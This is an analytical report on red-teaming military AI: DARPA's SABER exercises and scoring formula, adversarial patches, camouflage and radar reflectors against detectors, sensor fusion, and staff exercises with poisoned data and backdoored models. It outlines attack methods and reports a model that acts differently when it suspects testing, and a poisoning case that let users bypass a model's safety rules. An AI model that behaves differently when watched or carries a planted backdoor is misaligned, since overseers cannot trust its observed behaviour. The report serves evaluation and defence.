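In the first exercise, a driverless vehicle has to cross rough country to a goal. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an interview with Bastian, mentions supply runs and casualty evacuation as uses for autonomous systems. One bidder assumed the vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this in its reply.

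The vehicle's software works in three stages, and an error in one affects the next.

1. **Perception.** Models use the sensor data to work out where the vehicle is and to label what surrounds it, such as grass, rock or water. They also build a map of small cubes of space, each marked as empty or occupied.
2. **Planning.** The software estimates which ground the vehicle can cross and how certain that estimate is, then chooses a route.
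3. **Control.** The vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes to follow the route.

Red attacks the vehicle's perception and expects the errors to affect its planning and movement. If a pattern makes tall grass look like rock, the planner may choose a detour or the vehicle may creep forward. The main measure for both sides is average speed, which blue tries to raise and red tries to lower.

The vehicle is likely to have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. DARPA told bidders that red would have to consider effects on several sensors. This makes it harder to make the vehicle detect a rock that isn't there, but it may not make it much harder to slow the vehicle down. A cautious planner could brake whenever its camera and lidar disagree, in which case red would need only to cause a disagreement.

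Attacks with very different effects can produce the same average speed. Suppose a vehicle normally drives at 20 km/h and averages 8 km/h over ten runs under attack. If it drove at 8 km/h in every run, ammunition for a unit 10 km away would arrive after 75 minutes instead of 30. If it drove normally in four runs and failed to move in the other six, most of the ammunition would never arrive. An attack that sends a vehicle to the wrong hill at full speed would not lower the average at all. The organisers should publish the individual runs and the share of vehicles that reached the goal, as well as the average.

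### Making drones fail their missions

The second exercise uses rotary-wing drones on reconnaissance and strike missions. The blue developers are adding AI so that a drone can finish its mission after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Bastian's slides show how red might exploit this. Red first jams the link, which cuts off the pilot who might have noticed an error, and then manipulates the data that reach the drone's sensors so that the AI flies it somewhere else.

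The drones differ from the ground vehicle in ways that matter to an attacker.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Camera and thermal |
| Light | Daylight and its own lights | Daylight or other ambient light only |
| Movement | Along the ground, constrained | In three dimensions, unconstrained |
| Where red can place an attack | Beside predictable paths | The drone may approach from any direction |

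Red has fewer types of sensor to fool on the drone than on the ground vehicle, but a patch on a roof has to work from every side and height, while a patch beside a track faces the oncoming vehicle. Bastian chose the two systems partly because they differ, hoping that methods that work on both will also work on other equipment. Success on two systems would be limited evidence of that, and DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicles and drones would operate independently, not in swarms.

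The measure is the share of missions that succeed, which is easy to understand but takes many flights to estimate precisely. If the drones complete 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 10 of 20 with one, the success rate has fallen by 30 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin of error on that fall is about 28 points either way. The result is consistent with an attack that does very little or one that ruins most missions. Each experiment lasts about a week, so the more attacks the organisers test, the less precisely they can measure the effect of each.

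### Four experiments in nine months

In month 1 of each exercise, red uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. The experiments in months 3, 6 and 9 add the tools the companies have developed. The target scores are 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline.

Bastian hypothesises that a red team with advanced tools and techniques can assess a military system more effectively than one without them. The month 1 experiment represents the team without them. But by month 9 the red team has also spent eight more months learning about the same vehicle, so it might have improved by 40% even with its old tools. The organisers could separate the two effects by giving a second team the same months of experience but only the old tools.

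Weather can also affect the results. A printed pattern that works in June may fail in February rain, or the vehicle may drive worse in February even without an attack. Each experiment therefore needs a new measurement of Blue's speed without an attack, taken on the same ground and preferably on the same days as the attacks.

### How the score works

SABER scores the red team with one number:

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C), with P = N/B

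- **B** is blue's performance without an attack, and **N** is its performance under attack.
- **P** is therefore the share of blue's performance that survives. It is 1 if the attack does nothing and 0 if the vehicle never moves.
- **T** is the time red needs to generate and deliver the attack, as a fraction of a maximum. **C** is the cost, on the same kind of scale. The organisers decide how to set the scales after the baseline experiment.
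- **θP**, **θT** and **θC** are weights that add up to 1 and state how much each quantity matters.

The denominator is a weighted average of three quantities that red wants to keep small, so R rises as red does better. If all three are at their maximum, R is 1.

Suppose the weights are equal, at one third each. Red's attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 20 to 8 km/h, so P is 8/20 = 0.4. The attack takes half of the maximum time (T = 0.5) and 30% of the maximum cost (C = 0.3). Then

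R = 1/((0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3) = 1/0.4 = 2.5.

To meet the 40% target, red needs an R of 3.5. It can get there in very different ways.

| Attack | Vehicle's speed | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 km/h | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Same effect, quicker and cheaper | 8 km/h | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Stronger effect, same time and cost | 1.1 km/h | 0.055 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.5 |
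| Weaker effect, much quicker and cheaper | 10 km/h | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.75 |
| No attack | 20 km/h | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Red can meet the target by cutting time and cost, without slowing the vehicle any further. It can exceed the target with an attack that does less damage than the baseline. If time and cost stay the same, red has to bring the vehicle almost to a halt to meet the target. A higher R is therefore not evidence that the vehicle is easier to stop. It may still help red, since an attack that a unit can prepare in a day is more useful than one that takes a month.

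The last row shows a problem with equal weights, because a red team that does nothing scores 3.0 and beats a team that cuts the vehicle's speed by 60%. An attack outscores doing nothing only if the weighted performance loss it causes exceeds its weighted time and cost. Raising the weight on performance to 0.6 and lowering the other two to 0.2 solves the problem in this example. The baseline attack still scores 2.5, while doing nothing scores 1.67. The organisers can choose such weights, and they should check them against a team that does nothing before the first scored experiment.

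Bastian designed the score to show a range of worthwhile trade-offs, and his slides plot performance, time and cost on separate axes. That plot would be more useful to a commander than R. The weights may also change between the two exercises, so the ground team's R isn't comparable with the drone team's.

The formula has no separate terms for detectability or human supervision. DARPA plans to experiment with how hard the attacks are to detect, but two attacks that slow the vehicle equally get the same R, even if blue notices one at once and never notices the other. DARPA also says red's effectiveness will depend partly on a human supervisor's decisions. The formula reflects those decisions only if they change the vehicle's speed or the mission's outcome.

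### Two apparent errors in the slides

The slides for the second exercise list the mission success rate as B and the mission *failure* rate as N. Taken literally, these definitions make stronger attacks score worse. Suppose 80% of missions succeed without an attack and 30% succeed with one. The failure rate under attack is 70%, so P is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If red improves until only 10% of missions succeed, P rises to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and R falls.

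The solicitation defines P as the performance measure under attack divided by the same measure without an attack, and states that P lies between zero and one. The correct values are therefore 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the weaker attack and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for the stronger one. The table in the slides seems to mix up the formula's input with the result that red wants.

The slides also describe 1/R as "a proxy measure for operational security risk". Because R rises with red's success, 1/R falls as the vehicle becomes easier to attack. In the example above, red raises R from 2.5 to 3.5, so 1/R falls from 0.40 to 0.29. An official who read 1/R as a measure of risk would conclude that the vehicle had become safer.

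The solicitation's section on the metric does not mention 1/R, but it does confirm that red is trying to maximise R. Since a low 1/R means a high R, the only sensible reading is that a low value is a warning. It would be clearer to call 1/R a measure of resistance to attack. Even so, 1/R would not fully measure risk, which also depends on how likely an enemy is to try the attack and what happens if the supplies do not arrive.

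### Contracts but no public results

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025 but started later. According to HigherGov's procurement record *HR001126CE029* (2026), Lockheed Martin has a contract worth up to $4.7 million that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. DARPA received 51 bids. A second HigherGov record (2026) lists a BAE Systems contract with the same dates, worth up to $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Kitware leads work on physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

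BAE's task under SABER is to develop ways to find weaknesses. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes this task accurately, but its headline wrongly suggests that BAE is building defences, which SABER does not fund.

The solicitation allows four months of preparation before the ground exercise begins. If DARPA counts from 1 February 2026 and has kept to that plan, the experiments fall in these months:

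| | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ground vehicle** | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| **Drones** | March 2027 | May 2027 | August 2027 | November 2027 |

Three ground experiments should therefore have taken place by early December 2026. DARPA has not published results from any of them, so there is no public baseline, speed under attack or value of R.

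The lack of published results doesn't show whether the experiments succeeded or failed, because participants need a security clearance and contractors may publish only with DARPA's approval. An agency that found a cheap way to stop an army's vehicles would have good reason to keep it secret. DARPA's web page for the SABER programme describes the operational risks as "largely unknown", and they remain so to the public.

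### TORVICE: attacks on sensors and navigation

An earlier trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), tested real vehicles under attack, though it is uncertain how much of it concerned machine learning. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, held the trial in South Australia in late 2023 and announced it in early 2024.

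American and British autonomous vehicles carried out missions representing long-range precision strikes and the reconnaissance that supports them. The attackers used electronic warfare, lasers, and interference with the positioning, navigation and timing signals that tell a vehicle where it is and what time it is. The aim was to find out how well the vehicles kept working under these attacks and what would make them more resilient.

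These methods can defeat a vehicle without exploiting anything specific to machine learning. A bright laser can blind a camera so completely that a human driver watching the same video couldn't see either. Missing or false navigation signals would also hamper software that uses no machine learning.

Unlike an attack on a sensor, an input computed to fool a model leaves the camera working and the picture clear. A person looking at the picture sees a road with a strange poster beside it, but the model makes a mistake. This difference matters when an army decides what to buy, because an optical filter or a better antenna may stop attacks on a sensor without stopping the poster from fooling the model.

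A laser or projector that throws a computed pattern of light onto a road sign can stop a vehicle either by fooling its model or by causing glare. A trial can tell these effects apart by comparing the computed pattern with a random one of the same brightness. If both stop the vehicle equally often, the attack is probably just glare. If the computed pattern stops it much more often, the model itself has a weakness.

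The AUKUS governments have not published such a comparison, nor have they published how many missions the vehicles completed with and without attacks, how strong the attacks were, or which parts of the vehicles' software used machine learning. TORVICE is good evidence that the three countries can stage realistic attacks on each other's robots, but it provides no figure for the effect of adversarial machine learning and does not show that anyone tried it there.

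### The Marines and the cardboard box

The most informative public story about a field trial is in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who got it from Phil Root, a DARPA official. The story involves no computed pattern.

DARPA engineers developing a robotic system to detect approaching people spent six days with a group of Marines, who walked around in front of it so that the engineers could improve its algorithm. The engineers then made the test a game. They placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to approach from a long way off and touch it undetected.

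All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped branches from a fir tree and walked up disguised as a tree. Scharre says the system failed because the engineers had trained it on people walking, and none of these Marines looked like a person walking.

Humphreys gave the same explanation for the striped Russian trucks. The Marines needed no gradients or substitute model, but they had spent six days supplying the training data, so they knew that it included no somersaults. An enemy who had never seen the system would have had to guess what it had not learned, but could reasonably have guessed that it would miss people under a cardboard box.

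The story is limited as evidence because it is an official's recollection in a book, with no technical report to support it. Even if the Marines' attempts had been independent, eight successes out of eight would be consistent with a detector that catches such tricks up to 31% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. The attempts were not independent, since some of the Marines went in pairs. Scharre also gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up to the robot without a trick on the final day, so the detector may have been bad at finding anyone.

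Even so, it is a serious challenge to trials that test only computed attacks. A box costs almost nothing and takes a minute to find. SABER's formula has the merit of counting time and money, so it would give the box a high score. If the box leaves the detector with no detections (P = 0) and uses 1% of the maximum time and cost, R is 150 with equal weights. SABER's rules would also allow the box, since Bastian's solicitation includes physical changes to the surroundings that cause AI errors.

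Computed patterns have advantages over boxes and somersaults. A soldier can run, shoot and carry equipment in patterned clothing, but not while somersaulting. The designer can also recompute a pattern after blue retrains its model. A sentry watching the video might overlook a man in odd camouflage at a distance, but would probably be suspicious of a box crossing the road.

Simple tricks are hard to defend against because attackers can easily vary them. Engineers can add examples of people somersaulting or hiding under boxes to the training data in a few days, but the next group of Marines can crawl or hide under a blanket instead. KataGo's developers had a similar problem when training the Go program against one trick left it vulnerable to variations. Adding a second type of sensor may help more than training on more disguises. A thermal camera might detect a warm box, and radar would detect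 a moving object regardless of its appearance.

A field trial can measure what the computation adds by sending soldiers over the same ground in several conditions.

| What the soldier does | What the result is for |
|---|---|
| Walks up in ordinary uniform | Checks that the detector works that day |
| Wears a random pattern in similar colours | Measures the effect of any unusual clothing |
| Wears the computed pattern | Measures what the computation adds |
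| Uses any trick that costs less than the patterned clothing | Tests whether red needed a computed attack |

If the detector misses the uniform in 1 of 20 approaches, the random pattern in 9 and the computed pattern in 10, computing the pattern has added almost nothing, even though it would be true to report that the adversarial clothing worked half the time. If the soldiers' own tricks succeed in 18 of 20, blue should deal with those before it spends money on defences against patches. The organisers should also have a sentry watch the same video, because a trick that fools the model but not the sentry would not get anyone through the gate.

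## From simulation to the field: why measured effects change

Because field trials are expensive, exercise planners mostly have to rely on simulation results. The simulation-to-field gap is the difference between an attack's measured effect in simulation and its effect on real equipment. Attacks usually work less well on real equipment.

### A patch on its way to the detector

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to use printed patterns to hide cars from a detector that analyses overhead images. They had full knowledge of the detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv3. They printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*,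 ran new digital tests of the same designs and examined why the printed versions behaved differently.

The pattern begins as a file of random colours, which a computer adjusts to make this sum as small as possible:

L = S + 0.01 · NPS + 2.5 · TV

- **S** is the highest score the detector gives to any object in the picture. A low score means that it finds no car.
- **NPS**, the non-printability score, measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce.
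- **TV**, total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. Fine detail is hard to print and blurs at a distance.

The last two terms prepare the pattern for the field, and their weights affect how well it works. When Woo and Lee gave TV no weight, one of their patterns lowered the detector's scores by only 33% on average, even in a digital test. With a weight of 1, the average reduction was 81%. At 40, the pattern became almost a single colour and the reduction fell to 47%.

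Lighting also changes a printed patch's colours. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, placed a printed patch among household objects and varied one condition at a time. They measured the detector's mean average precision, which reflects how well it finds objects, labels them correctly and draws boxes in the right places. The detector scored 0.40 under a coloured lamp but 0.14 when they imitated the lamp digitally, so the digital test made the attack look much stronger than it was under the real lamp, even though they had trained a small neural network to match the digital colours to the real scene. The digital patch also worked at every brightness they tried, whereas the printed patch stopped working once the camera overexposed the picture.

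Bad weather weakens the detector as well as the attack. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated rain, fog and snow cut precision on unpatched cars from 56% to 34%. With a patch on the roof, precision was 6% in clear conditions and 7% in bad weather. The patch therefore reduced precision by 50 percentage points in clear weather but only 27 in bad weather. An umpire who compares an attack in the rain with a baseline from a sunny day will overstate the patch's effect, because the weather caused part of the drop.

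Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather while designing a patch does not help, which is true by their preferred measure, the fall in the detector's scores. But by mean average precision, patches designed with simulated weather did slightly more damage than those designed without it in all six comparisons. Woo and Lee also attribute the loss of precision mainly to the computed patterns, but a random pattern on the roof had already cut precision from 56% to 20%. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern, so it is unknown how much of their outdoor result came from covering the roof with any colourful pattern.

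The position of the patch matters too. Du and colleagues tested a sheet on the roof and a set of strips laid on the ground around the car. The table shows how much each lowered the detector's scores. The outdoor figures are for two parked cars in sunlight.

| Design | Digital test | Grey car outdoors | White car outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Strips around the car | 81% | 57% | 25% |

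The digital test ranked the designs in the wrong order. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by disturbing the car's surroundings, so a small error in placing them or a change of viewpoint spoils the effect. A sheet on the roof, by contrast, moves with the car. For a red team, a wrong ranking is worse than an inflated success rate, because the team would have chosen the weaker design.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, provide the best measurements of the effect of angle and distance. They attached printed patches to signs, books and a laptop and photographed them from many positions. For each photograph, they made two simulated versions from the same camera position. In one, they pasted the patch onto the picture as a flat overlay, and in the other, they placed it in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The table gives the attack's success rate.

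| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overlay was wrong by 60 percentage points at close range and steep angles, and it understated the attack's success elsewhere. The reconstruction was much better, though it overstated success at longer distances by 17 points. Both simulations look good in the last row because it doesn't show these errors. The tests used small objects a few metres away, so the figures are weak evidence about a tank seen from a drone. The method would suit a military range, since organisers could photograph a vehicle once and then test many camera positions on a computer.

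The camera and its software remove more detail. Suppose a drone's video is 1,920 pixels wide and shows 35 metres of ground from a height of 30 metres. A patch 1.2 metres wide covers about 66 pixels. From 120 metres it covers 16. If the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels wide before running the detector, only 5 are left, which is too few to show a complicated pattern. The car is still about 20 pixels long, which may be enough for the detector to find it.

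### RAND's drone and Jeep

Zhang and colleagues at RAND ran into this problem in their 2022 report. They trained three detectors on different collections of overhead images and computed patches using full knowledge of each detector. In digital tests, the patches cut detection by all three to nearly zero. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler, laid others along its route, and filmed it by drone from up to 400 feet as it drove through scrub and high desert.

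The printed patches caused detection errors at low altitude. At 100 feet, the detectors identified the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would require patches at least the size of football fields, which no vehicle can carry.

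The two tests differed in more than printing. The digital test placed patches on images from the datasets used to train the detectors, while the physical test placed them on a Jeep, which none of the detectors had a category for. Two of the detectors were not designed for desert, and one often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The experiment shows that an attack that works perfectly in digital tests can fail outdoors, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from printing, distance or unfamiliar terrain.

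The 100-foot limit is not general either. Du and colleagues flew their drone at 60 metres, or about 200 feet, and their roof sheets still lowered the scores of three parked cars by 25%, 49% and 79%. A drop hides a car only if it takes the score below the level at which the software reports one. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the software reports anything above 0.5, a 25% drop leaves the score at 0.68, so the car is still detected, while a 79% drop takes it to 0.19 and the car is missed. The football-field estimate also depends on the conditions, because it assumes a distant camera that records a vehicle as a small smudge. A lens long enough to show the vehicle clearly will also show the pattern on its roof.

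### Vehicle camouflage in 2026

Recent designs cover the whole vehicle, which gives the camera more to resolve. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a paired comparison. The researchers computed a camouflage against several detectors at once and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, then printed it on matte film and wrapped a 1:18 scale model in it.

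| Detectors attacked | Success in CARLA | Success on the scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to design the camouflage | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional networks, a common design | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Vision transformers, a newer design | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The loss is 9 to 11 percentage points, far smaller than in RAND's test. Liu and colleagues attribute most of it to differences between the simulator's scenes and the places where they photographed the scale model. A scale model also isn't subject to mud, road speed or the haze between a vehicle and a distant camera, so the loss on a real truck would probably be larger.

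Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, wrapped a full-size Audi in camouflage designed to fool driving systems that combine six camera views into one overhead map of the surroundings. In simulation, the camouflage cut one system's average precision from 0.618 to 0.191. On the real car, the same type of system missed the camouflaged car in 49.6% of the cases where it had detected the car in normal paint. Three other systems missed it in between 42% and 64% of such cases.

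The simulator and real-car results use different measures, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Comparing the new camouflage with an older one is more useful. In the simulator, the older pattern lowered precision only to 0.567, which made the new one look about eight times as effective. On the real car, the older pattern succeeded 30% of the time, and the new one was less than twice as effective. Some of that 30% may also have come from the car looking unusual, since Lyu and colleagues did not test a wrap with a random pattern.

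A physical test can also be artificial. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested 3D-printed cars 180 millimetres long in projected scenes, and the attack succeeded every time. A projected street has no dust, and the experimenters control its light. Across these three studies, success was 100% with projected scenes, 66–73% on a scale model and 42–64% on a full-size car. The attacks and detectors differed, so this is only a hint that success falls as tests become more realistic.

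### How often the detector gets a clear look

A vehicle under a video camera has to keep fooling the detector. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at 30 frames a second, an attack that works on 99% of frames still lets the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. The chance of staying hidden for a minute (1,800 frames) is then 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 70 million.

Zhang and colleagues state in a note that the calculation treats each frame as an independent trial, but a vehicle that the detector finds because it has turned side-on will still be side-on in the next frame. Suppose the attack still works on 99% of frames, but the detections come in bursts of 30 frames. Each burst accounts for all the detections in 3,000 frames, so the bursts begin 100 seconds apart. The last column of the table assumes that a burst is equally likely to begin at any moment while the vehicle is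 hidden.

| Average length of a burst | Average time between bursts | Chance of staying hidden for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 3.3 seconds | 1 in 70 million |
| 10 frames (a third of a second) | 33 seconds | 16% |
| 30 frames (1 second) | 100 seconds | 54% |
| 300 frames (10 seconds) | 17 minutes | 93% |

With the same 99% success rate, a launcher crossing a one-minute gap between two woods could be almost certain to be detected if the attack's failures are independent from frame to frame, or quite likely to get across if they are clustered. Clustering can also help the defender, because tracking software often ignores a single detection as a probable false alarm. If the software needs three detections within a second, independent failures would provide them in only about one second out of 300, whereas a one-second burst provides 30 in a row.

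At the success rates measured outdoors, a vehicle stays hidden only briefly even when detections cluster in time. If an attack works on 70% of frames and the detections come in one-second bursts, the vehicle stays hidden for an average of 2.3 seconds at a time. So although RAND's arithmetic does not hold, its conclusion that video would reveal a moving vehicle is still right for most of today's camouflage.

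A success rate averaged over many angles can mislead, because a vehicle might stay hidden throughout one drone's pass and be visible throughout the next. Exercises should therefore measure how long each detection failure lasts. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), the researchers filmed a pedestrian from a slow-moving car and recorded how long the detector missed the person. It detected the pedestrian reliably with a blank sheet of paper on the chest, but never when the patch was there instead.

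### Reflectors and radar

Radar requires a different kind of attack because paint has little effect on it. Zhang and colleagues studied synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. They used corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and appear as bright spots in the image.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reflectors only in simulation. A detector trained to find ten types of vehicle had a mean average precision of 57%. Adding the computed echo of a one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle cut this to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After they retrained the detector on pictures that included the centred reflectors, it scored 56% against them.

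They judged reflectors a poor tactic because blue can retrain and because a bright spot attracts attention. The first reason rests on a test in which red did not move its reflectors after blue had retrained. The second is strong if an analyst looks at the picture. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a method that searches for the best positions and directions for a set of reflectors when red does not know where the radar will be. Four reflectors fooled one recognition model 69.1% of the time, also in simulation. Lemeire and colleagues found no published case of anyone carrying out such an attack against a flying radar, so it is unknown how much the effect would change in the field.

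### Would several sensors help?

Zhang and colleagues' main advice is to combine sensors. In their scenario, blue has cameras, radar and equipment that intercepts radio conversations, and a printed patch affects only the cameras. They add that blue must combine the sensors well, and give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. A majority vote would not have helped, because two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a running record of every object, even when the object's classification changes.

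They assume that red attacks one kind of sensor at a time. They did not test an attack on all three kinds, and the attacks in the camouflage and reflector studies above also target one kind each. For a rough calculation, suppose each sensor independently detects a vehicle 90% of the time, an attack on a sensor cuts that to 10%, and each sensor raises a false alarm at 5% of empty sites. Blue can report a vehicle when any of the three sensors detects one, or only when at least two do.

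| Situation | Any one sensor | Two of three |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Red attacks the camera | 99.1% | 82.8% |
| Red attacks the camera and the radar | 91.9% | 17.2% |
| Red attacks all three | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Empty site (false alarms) | 14.3% | 0.7% |

Voting among the sensors and trusting any single sensor both work reasonably well against an attack on the camera alone. The vote's performance drops sharply when the attack covers two sensors. Trusting any single sensor works much better in that case, but it produces 20 times as many false alarms, and red can cause more with decoys.

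Red can attack all three sensors without computing a separate attack for each. It can defeat the radio intercepts by keeping silent. If it has to talk, tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that crude methods are enough. A speaker-recognition model's accuracy fell from 82% to 70% under a computed attack, but to 32% when they lowered the recording's sampling rate. The computed attack failed over a real radio because ordinary noise destroyed it. For the other two sensors, Chinese military writers already propose coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar and heat profile. Combining sensors is still good advice, since it forces red to do more work and coordinate it, but an exercise that lets red attack only the camera will exaggerate the benefit.

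### What remains of RAND's conclusions

Printed attacks are usually less effective than digital ones, and video gives blue many chances to detect a moving vehicle. Zhang and colleagues judge that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk than academic papers imply. That is still reasonable for long surveillance by several sensors supported by analysts, but less so for a munition with a single camera and a few seconds to recognise its target. If an attack hid vehicles from such a munition half the time, it could save many of them.

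RAND's claim that mobile vehicles cannot usefully carry such patterns no longer holds. Du and colleagues cut the detection scores of two moving cars by 66% and 71% with patterned sheets on their roofs, and Lyu and colleagues hid a full-size car about half the time by wrapping it in a pattern. The 100-foot limit applies only to RAND's own equipment.

Retraining against a known attack can restore blue's detector, but not always fully. Lyu and colleagues retrained their detectors on 500 simulated pictures of the camouflaged car. One recovered almost completely, from 0.191 to 0.615, but another rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, well short of its original 0.721. They tested both retrained detectors against the same camouflage used in the retraining.

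RAND's view that red often has cheaper ways to hide remains plausible but largely untested. The 2026 camouflage studies compare their patterns only with other computed patterns, so they don't show whether the patterns work better than a camouflage net, which a commander would want to know.

### When simulation understates the danger

A simulation can also make a system look safer than it is, especially if it tests attacks one at a time. Suppose a strike drone's AI picks the wrong target on 5% of ordinary missions and on 50% when red has laid out a deceptive pattern, and the human pilot catches 80% of these errors. With deception alone, the pilot misses an error on 10% of missions. Jamming the radio link removes the pilot's check, so errors go uncaught on 5% of missions with jamming alone and on 50% when red combines it with deception.

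| | No pattern | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Link working** | 1% of missions fail | 10% fail |
| **Link jammed** | 5% fail | 50% fail |

Jamming alone adds 4 percentage points to the failure rate, and the pattern alone adds 9. An analyst who adds these to the normal 1% will predict a 14% failure rate for the two together, but the true rate is 50%. DARPA's SABER programme is valuable partly because its red team may combine methods.

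A defence can also look strong because nobody has yet invented the right attack. Lyu and colleagues tried six earlier patterns on the multi-camera system, and the best lowered its precision only from 0.618 to 0.559. Their own first attack, which disturbed the system's whole overhead map, lowered it only to 0.612. The target car fills only about 3% of that map, so changes elsewhere obscured the useful signal. When they restricted the calculation to the area around the car, precision fell to 0.191. A red team that had stopped before that step would have reported that the vehicle was safe. One team's failure with known methods is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the team had only a few weeks.

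Real opponents also choose the conditions for an attack and adapt when it fails. Yuan and Zhang's patches succeeded 45% of the time over all camera positions, but 67% of the time at steep angles from one to three metres. An attacker who can choose where the camera will pass should expect a success rate closer to 67%. The attacker can also reprint a patch if its colours look wrong in sunlight, or compute a new attack if blue retrains, as the attackers of the Go program KataGo did. A simulation with a fixed pattern and random camera positions omits these choices. It should at least include a run in which red picks the conditions and another in which red responds to blue's fix.

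A language model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that this Anthropic model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A planning assistant that ignores a planted instruction in an obviously fictional war might obey the same instruction in a routine supply report. Organisers can check for this by hiding some tests in ordinary work and comparing the results with those from open tests.

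## Staff exercises with corrupted data and tampered models

A tampered planning tool does harm only when officers act on its advice. Staff exercises can show whether they will, because officers in a headquarters can compare the advice with other sources of information.

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, write that the rise of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They note that American, Russian, Chinese and Israeli forces are adopting decision-support tools, which analyse information and recommend actions. The US military uses one such tool, the Maven Smart System, for tasks including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, urges the United States to poison its adversaries' AI covertly. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026),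 it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoned models in its own systems.

### Planting the fault beforehand

Poisoning a model may take months, while a staff exercise usually lasts days. An attacker poisoning a language model through public text must publish the text, wait for a developer to collect it, and hope that it survives filtering and still affects the finished model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this a "spray and pray" operation, but reports a case in 2025 where it worked. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for the Israeli institute INSS, explains that people who rely on a poisoned system meet the effects much later, in a search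 result or a recommendation, and may never see the altered data.

Organisers can do the attacker's work in advance. They plant altered data, or a model with a backdoor they know about, and start the exercise when the fault begins to matter. Then they watch who notices the fault, how they notice it, and what they do about it. This is better than announcing that the red team has poisoned a model, because the staff can examine real outputs and the umpires do not have to invent them.

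| What the organisers plant | What the staff might notice | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A false report in the tool's document store | Advice that conflicts with another source | A call to the unit that supposedly wrote it |
| Altered training records, and a model trained on them | The same kind of mistake again and again | A comparison with the original records |
| A model with a backdoor, and its trigger | Strange advice in a few cases only | Tests with and without the trigger |
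| A substitute model file | Possibly nothing | A checksum |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums against an attacker who swaps one model for another. A matching checksum shows only that the headquarters has the file its developer approved. If the developer trained the model on poisoned data, the checksum will still match, and a staff that relies on it will clear a bad model. An exercise can deliberately include this case.

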